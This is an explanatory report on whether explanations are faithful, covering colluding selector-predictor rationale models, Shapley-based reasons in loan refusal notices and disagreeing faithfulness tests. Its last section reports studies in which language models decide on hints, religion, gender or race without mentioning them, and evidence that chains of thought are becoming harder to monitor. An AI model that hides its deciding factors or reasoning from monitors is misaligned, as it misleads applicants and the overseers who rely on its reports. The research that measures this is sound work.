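Researchers often call such a code "collusion" between the selector and the predictor. A rationale can also be misleading because of correlations already in the data. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, point out that ratings of a beer's taste and appearance tend to go together, even though a pleasant taste is no reason to praise the appearance. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, give the example of a film review with the words "received a lukewarm response". The phrase is a good clue that the review is negative, but it reports other people's opinions instead of a fault in the film. Such words help predict the label, so the training objective rewards selecting them, just as it rewarded the horse classifier for using the source tag.

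Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that selection can create misleading correlations even when the data contain none. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. The predictor receives only the full stops that the selector passes on. If an untrained selector happens to pass one on from 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, then 60% of the full stops reaching the predictor come from positive reviews. In symbols, where g is the selector:

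P(positive | full stop) = 0.5, but P(positive | full stop, g) = 0.6

If the selector happens to pass on full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for passing on even more full stops from positive reviews, so the accidental difference grows. The selector does not need to have information about the label at the start, so this process could also explain how collusion begins.

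To test how easily a predictor learns accidental patterns, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random excerpts reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same excerpts, which suggests they contained little evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

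The experiment has two weaknesses. The 95% figure did not carry over well to new reviews, so it shows that a predictor can fit accidental patterns but not that a stable code developed. The 58% figure may be too low, because the second predictor had never trained on fragments.

### Looking for accidental signals with an attacker

Liu and colleagues (2025) look for these patterns with a third network, called an attacker. From each review, it picks an excerpt that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative one. A predictor that relies on real praise is harder to fool, since negative reviews contain less of it.

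The attacker succeeded very often against the standard system. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it received one of the attacker's excerpts. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, no better than guessing.

A high success rate does not prove that the predictor uses a meaningless signal, because a negative review can contain real praise. This also raises the worry that the extra training could teach the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. Liu and colleagues (2025) answer with a calculation. Suppose that a phrase of real praise appears in a share p₁ of positive reviews and p₂ of negative ones. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive then settles at:

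1 − p₂ / (2p₁ + 2p₂)

This is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is no rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones.

They tested the method on six sets of reviews, covering the appearance, aroma and palate of beers and the location, service and cleanliness of hotels. An F1 score measured how closely the rationales matched the words people had marked, with 100 as a perfect match. The method raised the standard system's score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.9 to 13.6 points. Each comparison used a single training run, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On two datasets of graphs, where the rationale is a set of connected points, the average gains over five runs were 3.6 and 1.4 points, both small relative to the variation between runs.

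The problem would not have shown up in prediction accuracy. The standard system classified 97.5% of the hotel service reviews correctly, but its rationales had an F1 score of only 33.5.

### Remedies and what they assume

Yu and colleagues proposed the penalty in the last row of the beer-review table. They train a third network to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, and penalise the selector when that network does well. A selector that passes on only a comma leaves out all the evidence, so it is penalised heavily. The method assumes that a short rationale can hold nearly all the evidence, but reviewers often make the same point several times. Even with the penalty, the label could be predicted from the leftover words with 73.6% accuracy.

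Chang and colleagues add a second selector for each class. For the positive class, the first selector picks excerpts from positive reviews, and the second picks excerpts from negative reviews that could pass for positive ones. Another network tries to tell the two apart. If the first selector picks full stops, the second can too, because negative reviews also contain them. But if "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the second selector can pick it in at most 5% of its excerpts. The first selector therefore does best by picking words that are much more common in positive reviews.

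The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so it does not cover codes that use word order or combinations of words. The method also does not protect against correlations in the data, such as praise for a beer's taste being more common when the reviewer likes its appearance. In the figures that Liu and colleagues (2022) compiled, the method raised F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma.

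During training, Storek and colleagues inject noise by randomly replacing some words in the rationale before it reaches the predictor. They mostly replace words that are common across documents, which they take to be unimportant. A comma would often be replaced, making it an unreliable signal. On film reviews, the method raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3 and accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9%. On a fact-checking task, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5 but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. Common words can matter, however, and the system sometimes left out "film" when it belonged in the rationale. A code made of rarer words would also be more likely to survive the noise.

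Liu and colleagues (2022) found that predictors tend to learn faster than selectors, and so fit poor excerpts before the selector has learned to choose better ones. Excerpts were best when the predictor learned at about a fifth of the selector's rate. They made both networks share an encoder (the part that turns words into lists of numbers) instead of tuning this rate. To select well, the encoder has to learn which words are uninformative. They prove that an ideally trained predictor with this encoder gives the same output for every excerpt made up only of uninformative words, so a comma and a full stop can no longer stand for different labels.

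Real networks are not ideal, so the researchers also tested the method by planting a code. Before joint training, they taught the selector to signal the label by keeping or dropping the first word, until this signal was right about 75% of the time. After joint training, the standard system reached 87.6% accuracy but an F1 score of only 8.8. With a shared encoder, accuracy was 84.8% and F1 was 51.0. The planted code still lowered the shared encoder's F1, which was 67.0 without it. The shared encoder also did not prevent mistakes caused by correlations in the data. For one positive review of a hotel's cleanliness, the rationale was about the breakfast and friendly staff.

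Yue and colleagues address these correlations using reviews in which people have marked the words that justify the label. They first train an ordinary unsupervised system and run it on these reviews. Any run of three or more words that the system selects but people did not mark counts as a shortcut. They then train the predictor to treat shortcuts as uninformative.

On film reviews, F1 rose from 28.1 to between 33.2 and 37.4, depending on the version of the method. Some of this gain came from the human markings, since ordinary training with the same markings gave 30.4. The method needs people to mark some of the training data (25% in these tests), so it is not fully unsupervised. It also assumes that unmarked words are not genuine reasons. Storek and colleagues found that the markings in this film dataset were inconsistent, with some covering a few words and others several sentences.

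Most of these studies judge rationales by how well they match human markings, which measures plausibility. A selector could still encode the answer through its choice among words that a person would have marked, for instance by picking one phrase of praise over another.

### Testing for a hidden code

Jethani and colleagues test for a code by giving the rationale to a new predictor, EVAL-X, that has never trained with the selector. During its training, each part of the input has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the content or the label. EVAL-X therefore learns to predict the label from the visible parts, but can't learn a code based on which parts the selector chooses. If the original predictor does well on the rationales and EVAL-X does badly, the selector was probably encoding the label in its choice of parts.

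The training data for the new predictor is crucial. An earlier test, ROAR, trains a new predictor on the selector's own excerpts. But if the selector has reduced every positive review to a full stop and every negative one to a comma, the new predictor will learn the same code and score just as well. A predictor trained on complete reviews may do badly on any excerpt because it wasn't trained on fragments, so a low score could mean either that the excerpt is a code or that it is a good rationale in an unfamiliar form.

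On the digits, L2X's own predictor reached 96.0% accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected, but EVAL-X reached only 11.4% from the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For a method called INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. The L2X figure needs some caution because EVAL-X normally trains with about half the pixels visible and is rarely trained on just one. But a single pixel shows little more than whether there is ink at one point, so its content could not have identified 96% of the digits.

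Jethani and colleagues also adapted the test into a remedy called REAL-X. They train the predictor on inputs with random parts hidden, then train the selector to choose parts that help this predictor. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, training cannot produce a code between the two. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the regions selected by four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

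The same approach could be useful wherever two models train together to pass on information, including the verbalizer and reconstructor of an NLA. But it cannot detect misleading correlations in the data. A predictor trained on random fragments of beer reviews would also learn that praise for the taste tends to accompany a high rating for appearance, and would treat that praise as a good rationale. To find this kind of fault, researchers have to break the correlation, for example by testing on beers that taste good but look bad.

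## Reasons for refusing a loan when inputs are correlated

Correlations in the data also make it harder for a lender to explain why it refused a loan. A credit file usually describes the same debts and missed payments in several ways, so an explanation method has to divide responsibility for the refusal among overlapping entries. There is no list of correct divisions to train such a method on.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Lenders do this in a letter called an adverse action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which people benefit from being told the particular reason, such as a recent change of job, and not only that they fell short of the lender's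 standards. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists some reasons from the official sample form, including "length of employment" and "bankruptcy".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The law therefore requires faithful explanations but lets lenders choose among various methods of selecting the reasons, without prescribing a test of faithfulness.

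The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in 2025. Under a new rule, the agency also stopped using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination in lending cases (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The duty to give accurate reasons remains in force (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

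### How Shapley values divide a refusal

A popular kind of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. To apply them to a refusal, the lender compares the applicant with a reference, such as someone it would accept. Starting from the reference, it switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch raises the score. The result can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. In the form given by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the value for factor i is:

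φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here M is the number of factors, R is one ordering of them, and S_R is the set of factors that come before i in R. In the lending case, v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's values.

Suppose a high score leads to refusal, and the score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.2 if C is present. A and B could be two records of late payments, and C a short credit history. An applicant with all three features scores 0.9, and a reference applicant with none scores 0.1. C adds 0.2 whatever order the features are added in. A adds 0.6 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so it adds 0.3 on average, and so does B. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, which add up to the 0.8 difference between the two applicants' scores.

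Now suppose the late payments appear in four redundant columns instead of two, and the lender treats them exactly as before. Only the first of the four to switch raises the score, so each gets 0.6/4 = 0.15. C still gets 0.2 and now ranks first among the reasons, although late payments account for 0.6 of the 0.8.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), at the US bank Wells Fargo, encountered this kind of splitting in a procedure they proposed for selecting reasons. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, they simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten characteristics and trained a neural network to predict who would default. They refused applicants whose predicted risk p was above 25%. For each refusal, they took the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), between the applicant and a low-risk reference, and divided it among the ten characteristics.

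One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 85.8%. Three measures of overdue payments received 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, while the age of the applicant's first credit account received 26.5%. On this list, the account's age looks nearly as important as the leading measure of overdue payments. When Nair and colleagues treated closely related inputs as one factor, overdue payments received 75.7% and the account's age 30.2%. (These add up to more than 100% because other factors counted slightly in the applicant's favour.)

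Grouping correlated inputs also avoids creating some impossible applicants. Switching one input at a time can produce an applicant with four overdue accounts and no overdue debt, and the model's score for such an applicant is unreliable. But someone has to choose the groups, and the choice can change which reason comes first.

### An experiment with correlated inputs

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, measured how much correlation affects attributions in general. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so they knew how much each input mattered.

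They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They then ranked the inputs with four explanation methods:

- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case.
- Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy.

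Cickovic and Serafino compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse order. They repeated the experiment 500 times. Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the inputs were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs of little or no importance rose to the top.

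These results are strong evidence that attributions are a poor guide to what causes people to default, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the models. The true ranking came from the weights that generated the data, but a model trained on correlated inputs can make good predictions with different weights. For example, if default depends on the size of a loan, a model may rely on the monthly repayment instead. An explanation that names the repayment would be faithful to the model, but the experiment would count it as an error.

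One proposed approach is to group related inputs and test how the output changes under "what if" variations. When many inputs are correlated, finding meaningful groups can be a research task in itself.

Shapley estimates can vary from run to run even when the data is fixed, because software usually approximates them from a sample of reference cases. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), rerunning the same procedure on one high-confidence refusal produced lists of the top three reasons with none in common. Explanations could appear stable on measures based on the size of the values even when the order of the leading reasons changed substantially.

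*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an input that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one, so more computation would not remove every problem. The proof does not show how often this happens in lending.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. The two differ in how the method fills in the inputs it has not yet switched to the applicant's values.

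Interventional Shapley values ignore correlations when filling in these inputs. For a linear model with weights β, they reduce to a simple formula, where μ_i is the average value of input i:

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

An input that the model doesn't use has a weight of zero, so it gets no share. But the method may have to score impossible combinations of inputs.

Observational Shapley values fill in the missing inputs with values typical of people who share the known ones. This avoids impossible combinations but can attribute part of a prediction to an input the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but body mass index still received an observational Shapley value because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. In a refusal notice, the same effect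 could lead a lender to name a factor it never scored, which the CFPB commentary forbids.

To compare the two versions, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they changed up to ten of the highest-ranked inputs to their average values and measured the change in predicted risk. Risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking. But the experiment largely tested the method against its own definition, because for a linear model the interventional ranking is based on how much the log-odds change when an input moves to its average.

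Interventional values are a better fit for a notice about the factors a lender actually scored, but observational values may still be useful for revealing that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic the lender deliberately left out. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card in 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles even though gender was not an input.

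### Three tests that can disagree

Even after choosing a method, a lender or auditor may want to test its output. Two common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Both apply to a rationale R, which here is a set of factors. They compare the model's score s for the full input x with its score for a changed input:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

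comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good rationale should have low sufficiency, because it should support the output without the rest of the input. It should also have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should weaken the model's support for the output.

In the example with factors A, B and C, the two tests rank {A} and {C} in opposite orders. Keeping only A gives a score of 0.7, so its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Removing A doesn't change the score because B is still present, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only C gives a score of 0.3, so its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Removing C gives a score of 0.7, so its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

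| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.2 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.2 |

The tests also give different results for a notice with two reasons. A and B score best on Shapley values and comprehensiveness, but A and C score best on sufficiency.

The disagreement also appears on real data. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words in film reviews by the model's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words, and by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), but attention did better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.097 against 0.112). These differences are small, and DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

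A third test, infidelity, applies to a full list of attributions φ. It was introduced by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The tester draws a change I to the input from a chosen distribution, uses the attributions to predict how much the score will fall, and compares this with the actual fall:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φᵀI is the predicted fall, and E is the average over the chosen changes. Lower values are better.

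The result can depend on which changes the tester makes. Suppose the tester removes A, B or C with equal probability. The actual falls are 0, 0 and 0.2, whereas the Shapley values predict 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The infidelity of the Shapley values is (0.3² + 0.3² + 0²)/3 = 0.06. An explanation that attributes 0, 0 and 0.2 to the three factors has a perfect infidelity of 0, although it gives no role to late payments.

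If the tester instead removes all three factors at once, the score falls by 0.8. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the other explanation predicts a fall of only 0.2, so its infidelity is 0.6² = 0.36. Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values minimise infidelity for one particular distribution of changes, so a tester who chose that distribution would always rate them best.

### The choices behind a test

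Shanklin and colleagues show that one can write each of these tests in a common form:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜_{ω∼ν} [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which comparisons the test makes, ℓ determines how it evaluates each comparison ω, and 𝒜 determines how it combines the results. They rewrote eight existing tests this way, including the following three.

| Test | Comparisons | What counts as good | How results combine |
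|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Infidelity | Make changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Predicted and actual falls match | Average |

They also built a model with four on-off inputs, along with three explanations of the same output. Each explanation came first on a different one of the three tests. The tests' disagreement therefore didn't come from random error or from comparing different models.

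Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. People may have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, apply the same general idea to different claims, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the second reason best explains the tests they examined. Naming A as a reason could mean that A is enough to produce a high score, which is nearly true in the example, or that the score depends on A, which is false while B is present. The sufficiency test checks the first claim and the comprehensiveness test checks the second, so both results can be correct. Which test to use depends on what readers will take the explanation to mean.

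### What the law settles about a bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examined the Wells Fargo procedure to see whether studying a real setting can settle such questions. The procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application, groups related inputs, calculates Shapley values for the groups and reports the groups with the largest values. They showed that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a particular test of faithfulness. They then asked whether the purpose of the notice justifies that test, concentrating on two of its choices.

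The first was the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be tied to the standard for approval, preferably close to the cutoff, because the lender uses the notice to explain why it refused this person instead of accepting them. The CFPB commentary supports this by listing applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable comparison, though it also allows a comparison with all applicants. The procedure permits a reference near the cutoff, but Nair and colleagues illustrated it with a profile whose default risk was 1.6%, far below the 25% limit.

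Even when refused applicants are compared with applicants near the cutoff, the reasons given can depend on which of those applicants are used. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and a model that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained each refusal by comparing the applicant first with a broad sample of those who had narrowly passed, then with only those narrow passers whom the model's decision trees treated most like the refused applicant. Changing the comparison set changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, although the model and the applicants' files stayed the same.

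One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit limit. When this applicant was compared with the broad sample, late payments contributed 1.87 to the difference in log-odds, and credit card debt contributed −0.07. When the applicant was compared with the more similar applicants, late payments contributed 0.61 and card debt 1.14. These similar applicants had all paid late too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits, so debt became the main difference.

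Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the change was unusually large, so the 32% figure is more informative, though it comes from simulated data. Errors in the model mattered much less in that simulation. When they replaced the trained model with the true risk formula and kept the references fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants.

The second choice was how to divide the effect of factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues found no clear answer. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments raise them by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds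 by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, an applicant who read this notice would not think to check it.

That is a weakness in the procedure, because a notice should help people improve their applications or correct errors. An obvious alternative, ranking each factor by how much the score would fall if that factor alone changed, fails when either of two factors is enough to cause a penalty. In the example with A, B and C, removing A or B alone changes nothing, so the late payments would not appear among the reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the same problem with duplicate records, where removing one copy has no effect because the other carries the same information, even though that information matters.

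The law does not specify which approach is right. Shanklin and colleagues leave open both that question and how to judge and combine the comparisons.

### Whether the tests are usable

Other researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), who judged some faithfulness measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who doubt that faithfulness is always a sensible goal when designing graph neural networks, which analyse networks of connected points.

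Shanklin and colleagues answer only part of this objection. Stating the claim being tested resolves the disagreement when two tests examine different claims, but it does not help when a test is unreliable even for a fixed claim, perhaps because removing factors creates unrealistic inputs. Their case study also shows how much can remain undecided even where a law requires accurate reasons and describes acceptable comparisons. A faithfulness score without a stated purpose is therefore little evidence of whether a refusal notice is accurate.

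This freedom of choice is a particular concern because the notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, and a lender could hide discrimination behind an innocuous reason. Huang and Hooker warn that companies can deliberately make a biased model's explanations look neutral. Discrimination can also go unmentioned when a language model makes the decision.

An auditor with access to the model can still get a definite answer to a more specific question, such as whether an applicant would have passed without the late payments, provided that the auditor changes every record of them together. In the example, removing only A leaves the score at 0.9, while removing both A and B lowers it to 0.3. If the cutoff were 0.5, the late payments would be decisive, regardless of how many columns recorded them.

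## Language models that leave the deciding factor out of their reasons

A language model that decides on loan applications can also write the reasons for its decisions. These read like a loan officer's notes, but they may leave out the deciding factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. In the rejection, it said the applicant's debt was too high for their income. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

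### Planting a cue

Researchers can test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation would mention it. The mention rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from 2023. Turpin and colleagues arranged the answer options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models argued for their wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position.

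*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, with hints that gave an answer outright, such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training. This training seems to help, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1's two rates suggests that the test also matters a lot.

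How often a model's reasoning omits a hint also depends on the type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three types on small Llama and Gemma models. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another put it in the prompt's metadata, and the third marked it with black squares. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so random sampling could not explain a switched answer. In every combination of model, question set and hint, the reasoning for at least 80% of the switched answers did not mention the hint. For the metadata and the squares, the share was close to 100%. With two larger models, the share was as low as 65% on one question set.

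These percentages are rough, because another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its judgements by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real mentions.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved this ability. Later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, could increase its control over what its written reasoning contains, as could training on text from other models.

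In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover compiles further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought, and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning down, so Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies. They nevertheless expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

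OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, also states that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

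A chain of thought can be uninformative even when the model needs it to reach the answer, contrary to what some researchers had hoped. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It defined three levels of necessity and found failures at each. For instance, a model may need to write out a calculation without writing down why it chose that calculation.

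Other models do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared ways of detecting whether such models had relied on a hint. Their success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

### Searching for biases nobody named in advance

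A planted cue can reveal only omissions that the tester thought to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for "unverbalized biases" that nobody has named in advance. These are attributes that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or not.

To start the search, software sorts a collection of applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It doesn't receive the tested model's decisions or reasons, so it can't tailor its proposals to chance patterns in them.

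For each attribute, the language model also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Following both instructions produces a pair of applications that should differ only in that attribute. To test for gender, one set of instructions changed "He/him" to "She/her", and another changed the name "Neil" to "Neila". A language model judge then discards attributes whose pairs also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.

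The tested model accepts or rejects each application in a pair. McNemar's test, a statistical method, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the attribute has no effect, any differences are due to chance and should go in each direction about equally often. Random variation between runs therefore adds noise to the test but doesn't favour either direction.

Testing many attributes increases the risk of false discoveries. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, testing 50 irrelevant attributes would produce 2.5 false discoveries on average. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of attributes tested. This keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%.

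For each pair where the decision changed, another language model checks whether the explanations mention the attribute as a reason, either in the same words, in a paraphrase or by implication. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as a mention, but dismissing the attribute as "not a factor" does. The search drops any attribute that the tested model mentions in more than 30% of these pairs. An earlier check on the original applications removes attributes that the model routinely cites.

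To reduce costs, the search begins with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at each stage. It abandons an attribute once the chance of a significant result falls below 1%, and it stops early if the evidence is already very strong. The threshold for stopping early is much stricter at the beginning:

α_s = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value corresponding to the corrected threshold. With 50 attributes, the corrected threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001, and z is 3.29. The threshold for stopping is about 0.000003 halfway through the data and rises to 0.001 when the search has used all the applications. Working in stages cost about a third less than testing everything in full.

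### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests 50 attributes. For one of them, a model judges 400 applications with and without the attribute. Adding it changes 52 decisions, 40 towards approval and 12 towards refusal, and three of the explanations in these pairs mention it. The attribute therefore raises the approval rate by:

(40 − 12) / 400 = 7 percentage points

If the attribute had no effect, the 52 changes would be like 52 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

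(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) ≈ 15.1

The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.00013. This is well below 0.001, the threshold corrected for 50 attributes, and would be significant even after a correction for 350. For a split of 34 to 18, the chance is about 0.04, which would be significant if the auditor had tested only one attribute, but 50 tests could easily produce such a result by chance. With 52 changes, the split has to be at least 39 to 13 to be significant after the correction for 50 attributes.

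The three mentions cover at most 3 of the 52 pairs, or 6%, far below the 30% limit, so the attribute counts as an unmentioned bias. The calculation leaves out the other 348 of the 400 pairs because the decision didn't change in them, so there was no effect to explain. Including them would make the mention rate look even lower.

The test doesn't identify which approvals depended on the attribute. The 12 changes towards refusal suggest that some of the 40 changes towards approval were also due to chance. The auditor can conclude that the attribute affects the model's decisions overall, but cannot tell a particular applicant that the attribute decided their case.

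### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The hiring data paired realistic résumés with a job description, while the loan and university applications were synthetic.

| Decision | Applications | Unmentioned attributes that helped applicants | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
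|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 1,336 | Being a woman (5 models), cues that the candidate is Black (5), speaking Spanish (1) | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loan | 2,500 | Being a woman (5 models), good English (3), formal tone (2), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| University place | 1,500 | Being a woman (3 models), belonging to a racial minority (4) | 2.6 to 6.0 |

Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race effects in the hiring data by testing for them directly. The search found them again without a predefined list of attributes to test, and it also found effects of attributes that the earlier study had not tested. For example, QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

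Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The direction of these effects is less certain than their existence, because adding an attribute may change what other details in an application mean. The hiring test also used only one job, software engineer, so it can't show whether the models would favour women applying to be nurses or chief executives.

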